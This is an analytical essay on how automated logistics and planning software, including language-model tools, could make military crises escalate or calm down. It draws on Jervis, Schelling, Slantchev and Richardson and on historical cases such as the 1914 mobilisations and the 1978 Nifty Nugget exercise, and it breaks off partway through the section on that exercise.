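# Automation in military logistics and operational planning, and its effect on escalation

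## What military logistics and planning involve, and where software enters

Military logistics is the work of moving armed forces and keeping them supplied. Operational planning is the staff work that turns a political or military aim into tasks, timings and resources for a campaign. Both involve a lot of listing, matching and scheduling, so they attracted early interest in automation. The US Defense Department was interested in automating parts of command by the 1960s, according to E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions*. Newer tools, including large language models (programs that produce text from patterns learned in very large bodies of writing), can draft plans, find routes and schedule cargo, which staff officers used to do by hand.

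Most public argument about artificial intelligence in war concerns weapon release, the decision to fire a weapon at a target. The usual safeguard is to require a person to approve the shot. But even when a person approves every shot, logistics and planning software may already have shaped where the forces are and which options remain. Has oversight neglected this earlier work, and would that matter, given that moving trucks and writing schedules kills nobody directly?

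In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano, researchers at the US National Defense University, argue that by the time a system requests approval for a strike, algorithms may already have made important choices, "from positioning forces to prioritizing targets". A policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly argues that software that ranks options shapes a decision before any human is involved, and that current US policy on lethal autonomy does not cover such software. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini hold that these tools raise problems as urgent as those of autonomous weapons, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that advise on strategy. C4ISRNET's commentary *Beyond killer robots* had already objected in 2022 to a debate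 "narrowly focused on autonomous weapons".

The charge of neglect is somewhat overstated. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) found in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* that UN talks had mainly dealt with lethal autonomous weapons, but its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* records a General Assembly resolution of late 2024 that took up military uses beyond weapon systems. Several of these critics also have targeting in mind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's worked example is a ranked list of targets and does not involve ports or fuel. One could read this focus as further neglect of logistics, or as a sign that logistics is mostly harmless. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) lean towards the second reading for at least some support work. They write that systems for jobs such as aerial refuelling will generally raise few ethical or legal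 difficulties, and that the main question is whether the machine can do the job.

### Supplying, placing and moving a force

Sustainment means keeping a force supplied, maintained, fuelled and medically supported so that it can keep operating. Even a small part of it requires a lot of information. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) divide the US Army's supply of artillery ammunition into four jobs. Staff forecast how much the guns will fire. They collect reports from every unit on what it holds, what it has used and what it will need over the next 72 hours. They check what the supply points have and write an order. Then they find trucks, crews and passable roads. Much of this still runs through spreadsheets, emails and chat messages, and the unit reports have a reputation for gaps and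 errors.

Force positioning means deciding where to place units, stocks and transport before or during a crisis. Force flow is the scheduled movement of units and cargo from home bases to a theatre of operations, the region where a campaign takes place. Positioning more in advance reduces the flow needed later, since ammunition already stored in the theatre does not have to be shipped. Contested logistics is supply and transport carried out despite an adversary's attacks, deception or disruption, which can make the quickest road a bad choice.

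### Software that informs, and software that acts

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or drafts a decision that a person formally makes. Such systems date from the 1970s, according to Wood and colleagues, and the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees that specialists built by hand. Current versions learn patterns from data instead. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of the software: taking in data of many kinds, generating information for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that carry out a decision, sharing its knowledge base with other users, and connecting directly to other military systems. For a logistics planner, the software could list the units most likely to run short and offer some options for resupplying them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) includes routing forces and allocating logistics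 among the tasks such systems can already help with.

The word "formally" in the definition covers a wide range of arrangements. A delegation level describes how far software acts by itself, and four levels are enough for most purposes:

1. It summarises.
2. It recommends.
3. It acts unless a person vetoes the action.
4. It acts without asking.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, use a slightly different five-level scale. Its lowest level already includes recommendation, and its upper levels differ in how freely a system selects and adapts its own actions. They argue that risk grows when people become less engaged, not simply when autonomy increases. They say that at the second level, where software shapes courses of action, the framing of the options starts to influence an officer before deliberation begins. If so, a tool that only makes recommendations can matter a good deal.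 They support this with argument and a general reference to intelligence and surveillance work, but no measurements.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) distinguishes how much a system automates from how close it comes to killing. A program that reorders truck tyres without human approval is highly automated but far from lethal, while one that suggests targets for an officer to accept or reject is close to lethal but only modestly automated. The weapons debate concentrates on systems that are both highly automated and close to lethal, so logistics software can reach the fourth delegation level without being part of that debate.

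### From a leader's aim to a movement order

US joint doctrine, which governs operations involving several armed services, divides planning into seven steps. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, groups the first two, planning initiation and mission analysis, under strategic guidance. The next four steps are developing, wargaming, comparing and approving courses of action, and the last is writing the plan or order.

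Planning begins with an aim, such as deterring an attack on an ally. Political leaders, or a senior commander acting for them, authorise the planning. Software can summarise intelligence for them, and it could also suggest what to do. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco imagine a system that alerts a combatant commander (the officer in charge of US forces in a region, for instance) to unusual behaviour by an adversary and suggests ways to deter it. A suggestion at this stage may influence the aim itself.

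In mission analysis, the staff work out which tasks the aim implies, what forces and supplies are available, and what limits apply. Software can assemble the readiness reports, stock levels and transport data. The commander approves the resulting mission statement, but nobody signs for each of the records it relies on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a small example from air strike planning of how that can go wrong. A scheduling tool is used to plan the delivery of four missiles of a type that only specially qualified aircrew may use. It finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two free pilots. If nobody has entered the pilots' qualifications into the system, the tool cannot determine whether they can fly the mission, and someone has to phone the squadron to ask.

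Next the staff develop courses of action, which are alternative plans to put before a commander. Wood and colleagues note that software can generate, evaluate and rank them. Senior staff officers decide which candidates go forward, and the commander may add guidance, but no order authorises the plans that drop out. An officer can reject a plan on the list much more easily than they can object to the absence of one the software never produced. The essay in E-International Relations illustrates the general point with a recipe in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the dish, even though the diner is still free to refuse it.

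The staff then wargame each candidate plan against the enemy's likely replies to find out where it fails. Software can play far more rounds than people can. Gamebreaker, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA launched in 2020, used AI to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial war games. Wood and colleagues observe that systems trained over millions of simulated games may discover strategies no commander would have considered, and also some that no commander can explain. A simulation can only produce reactions that somebody built into it or that the system learned. If it counts lost vehicles and days of delay but doesn't include a rival government that sees a troop movement as a threat, a plan that would alarm that government will still score well. NATO has been experimenting with generative AI that writes political events into games to test how allies respond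 to ambiguity, which would fill part of that gap. The results serve as advice to the staff, who answer for them, and do not authorise any action.

The staff then compare the surviving candidates by criteria such as speed, cost and risk. Software can do the scoring, but the result depends on how the criteria are weighted. If speed counts double, the fastest plan may win on that alone. The commander chooses a plan and signs it, and political leaders normally review the choice for a major plan. The commander's choice is the most visible human decision in the sequence, but it is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which officers check less because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything", which sounds very plausible for a busy headquarters.

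Planners develop the chosen course of action into a full plan, which includes a deployment database. In the US, this database is called the "time-phased force and deployment data", or TPFDD, and it lists what a war plan requires to be moved, from where, to where and by when. An older official definition, preserved in the Estonian online dictionary Sõnaveeb under *time-phased force and deployment data*, lists the contents as units already in place; units due to deploy, their routes and the order in which they should reach the port of arrival; cargo and personnel that belong to no particular unit; and estimates of the transport required. Planners have edited these files with software for decades. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) documents a US tool that could already plot a port's workload against its capacity.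 The commander approves the plan as a whole, probably without having read every line of the database in most cases.

A plan may also include decisions to be made later. US Army and Marine Corps staffs mark "decision points", when they expect the commander will have to choose, and use a matrix to show which events should prompt which response. Software could monitor incoming reports and warn when a decision point is near. The commander would still decide, under pressure, from options the staff prepared earlier.

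The final step is to issue the movement orders that send units to railheads and ships to ports. In US practice, the defence secretary authorises major deployments, and commanders and transport officers issue the many smaller orders. Software can draft these orders and pass them on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose an extension, not yet built, to Maven Smart System, the US military's best-known decision-support system. It would keep a draft ammunition order continuously up to date for the commander to review and send. The commander would still sign the order, but staff would no longer need to draft it first.

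Their other case, planning a day's air missions, best shows how much time such tools might save. This planning takes the US military 72 hours, including 12 to 18 hours to allocate aircraft, crews and tankers to missions. They treat allocation as mathematically the same problem as resupplying the guns or planning a parcel company's delivery round, in which limited carriers must make many deliveries on a schedule. They estimate that software could produce an allocation in minutes, and that the stage might take a few hours with human review. They also caution that leaders who see the fast part may underestimate how many people and how much time the judgement calls still need.

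### A port that is too small

An invented example shows how a transport problem can turn into a political one. A brigade (several thousand soldiers) has 12,000 tons of cargo and must arrive in an allied country within 20 days of the date leaders are due to decide. The country's port handles 500 tons a day, so unloading the cargo takes 12,000 ÷ 500 = 24 days. On day 20, the port has unloaded 10,000 tons and 2,000 are still waiting.

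Planners give the problem to scheduling software. Let *s* be the day on which unloading starts, with the leaders' decision on day 0, and let *r* be the tons handled per day. The schedule works if

*s* + 12,000 / *r* ≤ 20.

If *r* stays at 500, *s* has to be −4, so the brigade must start moving four days early, before leaders have decided. Keeping *s* at 0 requires an *r* of 600, and the software finds the extra 100 tons a day at a second port near the frontier. A combination also works, such as starting two days early with about 545 tons a day. All of these options satisfy the inequality equally well.

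A rival can see both fixes. It can watch the early ships being loaded, and if the leaders then decide against the deployment, they will have to turn the ships round in public. The second port brings 2,000 tons of military cargo, a sixth of the total, to a quay close to the border, which may look like preparation for an attack. The inequality accounts for none of this. A planner could rule out both fixes by requiring that *s* be at least 0 and removing frontier ports from the list. The software would then report that no schedule meets the date, and the staff would have to ask for four more days or a force with 2,000 tons less cargo. That choice is one for political leaders, but it would reach them only if someone had thought of the restrictions beforehand.

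How much the people in the example get to decide depends on the delegation level.

| Delegation level | What the port software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Reports that the move takes 24 days | Looks for a remedy |
| Recommends | Offers the early start and the second port | Picks one, or asks what else is possible |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces that it will book the second port in six hours | Notices in time and cancels, or does not |
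| Acts without asking | Books the port and sends the loading orders | Finds out afterwards |

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent, and the same cargo could cause any of the three. Escalation is deliberate when leaders intend it, as when they open the frontier port because they want the rival to see it and back down. It is accidental when nobody intended the act itself, as when someone enters a wrong date and software at the fourth level starts the loading four days early. It is inadvertent when someone intends the act but doesn't realize the rival will see it as escalation. For example, a transport officer with full authority approves the second port after proper review, to gain 100 tons a day, without realizing that the rival government has long regarded military cargo there as the first sign of an invasion.

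## How moving and supplying forces can escalate a conflict

The transport officer's decision to open the frontier port was logistically sound, but it alarmed a government. Long before planning software could recommend a port, political scientists and economists had explained how this can happen. They wrote about railways, reserves, bombers and troop commitments, so applying their work to automation takes some inference. But they identified which features of a movement can escalate a conflict, so we can ask whether software would make those features worse.

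### Why a rival reacts

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that a navy built to protect a state's shipping can also raid a neighbour's coast. Good intentions don't remove the problem, because future leaders could use the same ships to attack.

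Several of Jervis's examples concern transport. Railways were a frequent subject of diplomatic notes and intelligence work in the late nineteenth century because they changed how quickly an army could reach a border. When Britain and Russia divided Persia into spheres of influence, Russia asked for assurances that Britain would not build threatening railways in the British sphere. Arthur Balfour, the British statesman, valued Afghanistan because its few roads and lack of railways kept Russia from using its larger numbers near India. Jervis adds that a transport facility causes more alarm if it has no commercial value, since only a military purpose can then explain it. By that reasoning, 2,000 tons of military cargo would attract less notice at a busy container terminal than at a quiet quay near the frontier.

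Barry Posen applied similar reasoning to states with nuclear weapons. Posen (1982) warned in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* that a conventional war could push leaders into decisions they neither intended nor wanted. Posen (1992) argues in *Inadvertent Escalation* that ordinary land, air and naval operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if nobody blunders or prefers a nuclear war. A memo from the Stanton Foundation applies the argument to the period before fighting starts, when decision-makers may see deployments as more threatening to their nuclear forces than they are. Support units could easily cause this misreading. For example, tanker aircraft can keep defensive patrols in the air or extend the range of bombers, and a rival who sees the tankers arrive cannot tell which they will do.

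### Why movement is hard to take back

Governments also move forces to show that they are serious. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to make this signal believable. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front for something such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. Either helps distinguish a determined government from one that is bluffing.

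Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens, and that mobilisation also makes fighting more attractive relative to backing down, because it raises the state's chance of winning. In Slantchev's model, a defender holds some territory and chooses how much force to mobilise. A challenger then decides whether to mobilise in reply. If it does, the defender can give way, attack or resist, and if the defender resists, the challenger either attacks or backs down. The defender doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory.

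In one numerical example, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and anything from 0 to 1 to the challenger, whose costs of fighting are low. The defender does best by mobilising 0.25. A challenger that values the territory below 0.36 then leaves it alone, and one that values it at 0.55 or more mobilises so heavily that the defender gives way. If the challenger's valuation lies between those two figures, the two sides go to war. The probability of war is 19 per cent at the outset and rises to 30 per cent once the challenger has mobilised.

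Suppose the territory is worth 0.5 to the challenger. The defender would have needed to mobilise about 0.37 to deter it, and the challenger would have found it worthwhile to force a surrender only if the defender had mobilised no more than 0.23. The defender's 0.25 is too little to deter the challenger but enough to make forcing a surrender not worthwhile. The challenger's own mobilisation clears up the misunderstanding about how much it values the territory, but by then both sides prefer fighting to giving in.

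Slantchev's figures also show why halting gets harder after mobilisation. Before mobilising, the defender prefers handing over the territory, for a payoff of 0, to fighting, for a payoff of −0.02 at best. Once it has spent 0.37 on forces, giving way leaves it at −0.37, while fighting leaves it at −0.05 or better. It can't recover the spending either way, but the forces have improved its odds in a war, so it now prefers to fight.

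Stopping partway can also be dangerous because it can leave forces less ready to fight. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long passages on this from *Arms and Influence* by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling's main case is the European mobilisations of 1914, but bombers show the problem more clearly. On a warning, bombers take off and fly towards their targets, because circling would waste fuel if the war is real. If their commanders recall them, they land with tired crews and need refuelling, so they are less ready than if they had never left. A half-finished force flow could leave an army similarly unready, with tanks in one port and their crews in another.

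In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. If you threaten to drown both yourself and someone else in your boat, the threat is hard to believe. Rocking the boat is more persuasive because it might tip over. Schelling lists enlarging a troop commitment among the actions that create this kind of risk, and prefers moves that only the rival's withdrawal can undo. The risk accumulates, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster each week comes to nearly 10 per cent over ten weeks.

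Schelling notes that a government can make a threat of shared risk without realising it. But shared risk works as a bargaining tool because the rival knows what it must do to make the risk stop. If a scheduling program saves two days at a port in a way that raises the risk, the rival has no demand to comply with.

### What automation could add

Research on AI and inadvertent escalation has paid more attention to weapons than to transport. Johnson, at the University of Aberdeen, revisits Cold War theories to ask how AI might affect escalation between nuclear-armed rivals, particularly through its use in advanced conventional weapons. Those theories suggest at least five ways logistics and planning software could also affect escalation.

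One way automation can escalate a conflict is by shortening the time for political review. Slow staff work gives leaders time to change their minds, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. If software does that work in minutes, leaders lose that time unless someone deliberately adds a delay. Anyone reviewing the process for efficiency would probably count such a delay as waste.

Chinese military writers have openly discussed the loss of time. Chen Hanghui, of the People's Liberation Army's Army Command College, anticipated a battlefield "singularity", at which people can no longer keep up with combat and have to leave much of the decision-making to machines. Elsa Kania brought the idea to English-language readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The idea applies only partly to logistics, because planning may become too fast for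 people to supervise, but a brigade still takes weeks to ship. Other Chinese authors doubt that the technology is ready. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defence experts worried about military data and testing, among other obstacles. Those doubts are more relevant to accidental escalation than to the loss of time.

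Software may also choose movements for their efficiency that a rival takes as a sign of hostile intent. A rival might not notice the use of one frontier port, but a program that minimises delivery time will tend to put fuel, ammunition and repair crews as far forward as it can everywhere. An army preparing to attack would want them there as well. In the passages on Isegoria, Schelling makes this point about mobilisation, where preparing for a war took the same steps as preparing to start one. A human staff can produce the same pattern, but it may include someone who remembers how the neighbours reacted last time.

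Another problem arises if a program at the third or fourth delegation level moves stocks forward in anticipation. Leaders may then hold their first meeting with something like Slantchev's 0.25 already in place. They can still halt the movement, but they can no longer choose not to start it.

Cheaper troop movements might also be less convincing as signals of resolve. Schelling thought that shows of force impress nobody unless they are costly or risky. If software makes sending a brigade routine, a government may have to send two to look determined. Some credibility might remain, though. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's two and tested all four in experiments. Each could improve credibility when the cost was high, and one could even when it was low.

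Planning software can also remove options before leaders see them, as military staffs did before computers. Jervis reprints a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three cases: Britain builds and Russia doesn't, Russia builds and Britain doesn't, or both build. He favoured building, but never mentioned the case in which neither side builds, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. A reader can spot the gap because the memo lists only three of the four possible combinations. A shortlist from planning software doesn't allow this check, particularly if nobody programmed the software to include leaving forces where they are as an option.

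Sunk movement is the only one of these problems that requires software, or a junior officer using it, to have the authority to start moving forces before a political decision.

### Two planners reacting to each other

The remaining possibility is that each side's planning system responds to the other's movements. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could talk themselves into a war this way, as each one's fear of what the other fears multiplies a small initial danger. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, had already written down a simpler version for arms races:

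dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure restraint, such as the burden of paying for the arms a side already has. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would make each side arm even if the other had no arms.

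The race settles if *ab* > *kl*, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction across the two sides taken together. In that case, *x* settles at (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*). This level rises as *kl* approaches *ab*, because the denominator shrinks. If *kl* exceeds *ab* and the grievances are positive, the build-up never settles.

Jervis reaches a similar result in words. When defending is easier than attacking, a state can restore its security by adding fewer forces than its rival did. The rival then responds with a still smaller addition, and the buildup eventually stops.

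A step model with invented numbers illustrates the effect of planning speed. Each side starts with a forward force of 0. In every planning cycle, each side sets its force to 10 plus *k* times its rival's force in the previous cycle. This is Richardson's model in discrete steps, with *a* and *b* equal to 1, *g* and *h* equal to 10, and the same *k* for both sides. Political leaders review the situation once a week.

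| Planning cycle | Force on each side, *k* = 0.8 | Force on each side, *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 29.5 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 61.1 |
| 6 | 36.9 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 94.9 |

If staffs plan once a week, leaders find 10 units forward at their first review, whatever the value of *k*. If software plans once a day, seven cycles have passed by that review, and leaders find about 39.5 units forward when *k* is 0.8 and about 95 when it is 1.1.

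With *k* at 0.8, the force levels off at 50 units however fast anyone plans. Daily planners reach 39.5 units by the first weekly review. Weekly planners take until the seventh week, which gives leaders six earlier chances to object. Speed matters more when *k* is 1.1, because growth has no limit and only an outside decision can stop it. By the second weekly review, the daily planners have about 280 units forward on each side. Reviewing every day would reduce the force at the first review to 10 units. Forbidding the software to go beyond 10 without approval would do the same and take much less of leaders' time.

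The model doesn't include ships or budgets that can run out, and it assumes each side sees the other perfectly. Leaders never call each other between reviews. It counts a field hospital the same as a missile battery. Slantchev's example also shows that having more units forward doesn't necessarily make war more likely.

The most doubtful assumption is that a logistics program reacts to the rival at all. A program that only schedules what its users request does not, so its *k* is zero. The reaction might instead come through people. For example, an analyst might see the rival's troops arrive and raise the forecast of ammunition use, which would lead the software to send more shells forward. People would then determine how strong the reaction is, and the software would mainly determine how fast it happens.

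Even the best-known historical fit for Richardson's theory is disputed. Jervis thought the theory suited the years before the First World War, but an article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the great powers' chosen strategies drove that build-up, rather than a self-sustaining arms race. If that is right, fitting a reaction coefficient *k* to the figures would wrongly treat a series of decisions as automatic responses.

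### How better logistics could calm a crisis

The same theories also offer a serious argument for automation. In the passages on Isegoria, Schelling describes the worst confrontation as one in which each side expects to win if it moves first and lose if it is slow. Anything that makes waiting safer reduces the pressure to move first. Schelling writes that when neither side's forces need to go first to survive, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Jervis similarly argues that states a surprise attack cannot destroy have a margin of time and error. They need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat, and they can mobilise late and still survive.

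The port example can show this too. Suppose better scheduling of cranes and trucks raised the original port's capacity from 500 tons a day to 800. Unloading would take 12,000 ÷ 800 = 15 days, so it could begin as late as day 5 and still finish by day 20. Instead of starting four days early, leaders could wait nine days longer, and they would not need the port at the frontier.

The ability to stay ready for longer may help even more than speed. Schelling gives the example of Israel, whose army consisted largely of reservists. Mobilising them took so much of the workforce that the country could not stay ready for long, so its leaders had to choose between striking and hoping that both sides would stand down. He makes the same point about civil defence: people should be able to stay in shelters for a long time, partly so that a government never needs "to have a war quickly" because they can't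 bear to shelter any longer. Software that rotates crews, predicts breakdowns and keeps food and fuel arriving would let a country keep its forces ready for longer without using them. Where an enemy can attack supplies, spreading stocks over many sites would also leave it with less to gain from striking first.

Jervis's later essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* describes two paths to war. In a spiral, threats and preparations frighten the other side into a conflict that neither wanted. In a failure of deterrence, a state looks too weak or too hesitant to stop an aggressor. Jervis contrasts 1914 with Britain's conciliation of Germany, which ended in war twenty-five years later. A government that held back supplies for fear of causing a spiral could fail to deter an aggressor and so bring on a war.

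Slantchev's results give this view some support. In the model, crises that end peacefully tend to involve larger mobilisations than those that end in war, because one side has assembled enough force to make the other give way. In the example, war occurred because the defender mobilised only 0.25, when 0.37 would have deterred the challenger. Logistics software that let the defender assemble the extra force at lower cost might have kept the peace. If the challenger had the same software, though, all the cut-off points would move and the outcome would be unclear.

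Faster force flow can give one government more time to think by taking time away from its rival, which may respond by mobilising earlier. If the brigade can unload in 15 days instead of 24, the rival may lose nine days of warning. Jervis valued buffer zones and obstacles because they slow an attacker and give the defender time to prepare. This objection applies less to sturdier sustainment, since a well-protected fuel store near home does little to speed up an invasion. But sturdier sustainment can also support an attack. Air defences seem to be among the most defensive kinds of military equipment, yet Jervis notes that Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 depended on them to cover the battlefield. On balance, the stabilising case is stronger for logistics that help a force survive and wait than for logistics that get it to a border sooner.

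### Observations that would separate the two views

Jervis observes that the two accounts of war often lead to opposite advice, so it would be useful to know which one fits automated logistics better. The best evidence would be how governments use the time that software saves. If automation helps leaders wait, orders to move should come later in a crisis, after more political discussion. If it feeds a spiral, orders should come as early as before, or earlier, with fewer political decisions between movements.

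| What to observe | If automation feeds escalation | If automation steadies a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's response to an automated movement | It raises its own readiness, and each round is as large as the last or larger | It makes a smaller move or none, and the exchange dies out |
| Attempts to halt a movement | Leaders find that halting would leave the force exposed, and let it continue | Leaders pause the movement and resume it without losing readiness |
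| The plans leaders receive | Slower or less alarming plans drop out early | Leaders get more plans, including ones that keep forces at home |
| When challenges come | Soon after visible movements | When stocks are low or forces cannot stay ready |

Counting wars and troop movements would not show whether one causes the other, because governments send forces forward when they already expect trouble. The size of a mobilisation also matters. In Slantchev's model, a modest mobilisation can be more dangerous than a very small or very large one.

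A better comparison would keep the crisis the same and change the software. Two groups of officers could face the same scenario with the same forces, one planning weekly and the other daily, while a separate team played the rival and recorded how it interpreted each movement. The rival team's records would matter most, because a movement log shows when the second port opened but not why the other side was alarmed. Crisis games with language models can repeat such a comparison many times, though a model playing a frightened government may not react as a real one would.

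## Historical cases of plans and troop movements that shaped crises

Nobody can rerun a real crisis with a different planning method, but the records sometimes show what planners had settled in advance, what leaders wanted to change once the crisis began, and what their staffs told them. Four episodes have such records. In 1914, and in a US exercise in 1978, plans proved hard to change or to carry out. In 1983 and 2022, governments had to work out what another country's preparations meant.

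### July and August 1914

By 1914 the large continental powers all had schedules for calling up reservists and sending them by rail to a frontier. Germany's plan, usually called the Schlieffen Plan, assumed a war against both France and Russia. Russia mobilised slowly, so most of the German army would go west and try to defeat France before the Russians were ready. The railway schedule involved about 11,000 trains, spaced ten minutes apart, and took a year to prepare. The plan also made Germany's prospects depend on decisions made in St Petersburg, because the earlier Russia mobilised, the less time Germany had to defeat France.

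Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, wanted to mobilise against Austria-Hungary, which was threatening Serbia, but not against Germany. The general staff had no properly worked-out schedule for a partial mobilisation, and its officers warned that one would disrupt a general mobilisation if Russia needed it later.

For a week, military preparations and attempts at a settlement went on side by side.

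| Date | Military steps | Attempts at a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 July | Russia decides on preparations short of mobilisation | |
| 27 July | The Russian preparations continue | Sazonov suggests that the powers build a "golden bridge" for Austria |
| 28 July | Austria declares war on Serbia | |
| 29 July | Russia orders mobilisation against Austria only | Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, offers to obtain satisfaction for Austria if it accepts mediation |
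| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation | At 3 a.m. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, urges Austria to negotiate |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop | Grey is ready to abandon France and Russia if they refuse a reasonable German proposal |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia | |

Both emperors tried to change the plans their staffs had prepared. On the evening of 29 July, after a telegram from the Kaiser, Tsar Nicholas II withdrew an order for general mobilisation and ordered a partial one instead. Sazonov persuaded him to restore the general mobilisation the next afternoon.

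On 1 August, the Kaiser received a message from London that seemed to promise that Britain would stay neutral and keep France out of the war as well, according to *1914 Recalled*, a 1921 newspaper account. He wanted to send the whole army against Russia, but Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, refused. In his memoirs, reviewed in The Spectator (1923), Moltke recalled warning that the force arriving in the east would be "a mere mass of armed men", without organisation or supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870, would have given a different answer.

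The Kaiser then told King George V that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding the mobilisation, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. But he did change part of the plan by ordering Moltke to respect the neutrality of Luxembourg, which a German division was due to occupy on 2 August. His government also told Grey that no German troops would enter France before the evening of 3 August. Late on 1 August, London made clear that there had been a misunderstanding and no such offer existed, and the Kaiser let Moltke proceed.

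Historians have argued ever since about whether Moltke's answer was true. Hermann von Staabs, who had headed the general staff's railway department, published a book of tables and charts in 1925 to show that the railways could have moved four armies from west to east. Staabs was defending his department's reputation, and nobody tested the schedule. His case was also stronger on trains than on supplies, which were half of Moltke's objection. An army that reached East Prussia on time would still have needed food, fodder and shells that the staff had arranged to send elsewhere.

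The German staff had also drawn up a plan for an attack in the east, but HistoryNet points out that Moltke did not mention it to the Kaiser. The staff had stopped updating that plan in 1913 because keeping it current would have taken many hours of work on a war they did not expect to fight. By August 1914 the Kaiser had only one usable plan, largely because of that decision.

A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman wrote that leaders tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, debate how accurate this account is. Marc Trachtenberg argues that it has always appealed partly because it absolves politicians in every country, and that the politicians knew what they were risking.

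Much of his evidence concerns secrecy. Russian leaders tried to hide the measures of 24 and 25 July, which would make little sense if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document of 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French urged the Russians to announce that they were slowing their preparations while continuing them.

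Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a negotiation that might have succeeded, but he points out that military measures had helped to start it. German leaders had held firm because they thought Russia was bluffing, and Bethmann changed course only when he learned of the partial mobilisation. Consistent with the theory of costly signals, the partial mobilisation was believable because it was dangerous. It also helped to create the pressure that ended the talks.

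Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker, replying to him in the same forum, think he assigns Germany too little blame. Copeland argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because they expected Russia to grow stronger. If Copeland is right, the exact order of the mobilisations matters little, since German leaders wanted the war anyway.

Beliefs about war also made the schedules more dangerous than the railways alone did. Van Evera (1984) observes that railways, machine guns and barbed wire had all strengthened defenders, while Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. People who think a lead of a few days will decide a war can hardly let a rival gain it. Not everyone expected a short war. Moltke had predicted in 1905 that a war with France would be long and exhausting, but he still wanted to move quickly.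 In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, a memorandum to Bethmann dated 29 July, Moltke (1914) pressed for mobilisation against Russia and accepted that this would probably bring in France.

Trachtenberg has the stronger argument about what leaders knew, because people rarely hide steps they believe to be safe. The scene of 1 August is also weaker evidence for "war by timetable" than its fame suggests. The offer behind the Kaiser's request had never been made, and Germany declared war on Russia that same day. Even if Moltke had agreed and the trains had run perfectly, Germany would still have been at war in the east. The timetable did more harm in the days before, when it gave German generals a reason to treat each Russian preparation as time lost for Germany.

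### Nifty Nugget, 1978

The US government rehearsed mobilisation in the autumn of 1978 in an exercise called Nifty Nugget. It lasted 21 days and involved headquarters staff and leaders but no forces, according to NBR's *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness*. Civilian agencies ran a parallel exercise. The scenario was a sudden conventional attack in Europe, requiring the United States to send 400,000 troops there.

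Before the exercise, the Army, Navy and Air Force had their own transport agencies, which between them ran the aircraft, railway wagons, ships and contracts with civilian carriers that such a move would need. The services were supposed to coordinate deployments through a worldwide network of military computers, but inter-service rivalry and a dislike of computers had held back training on it for nearly two decades.

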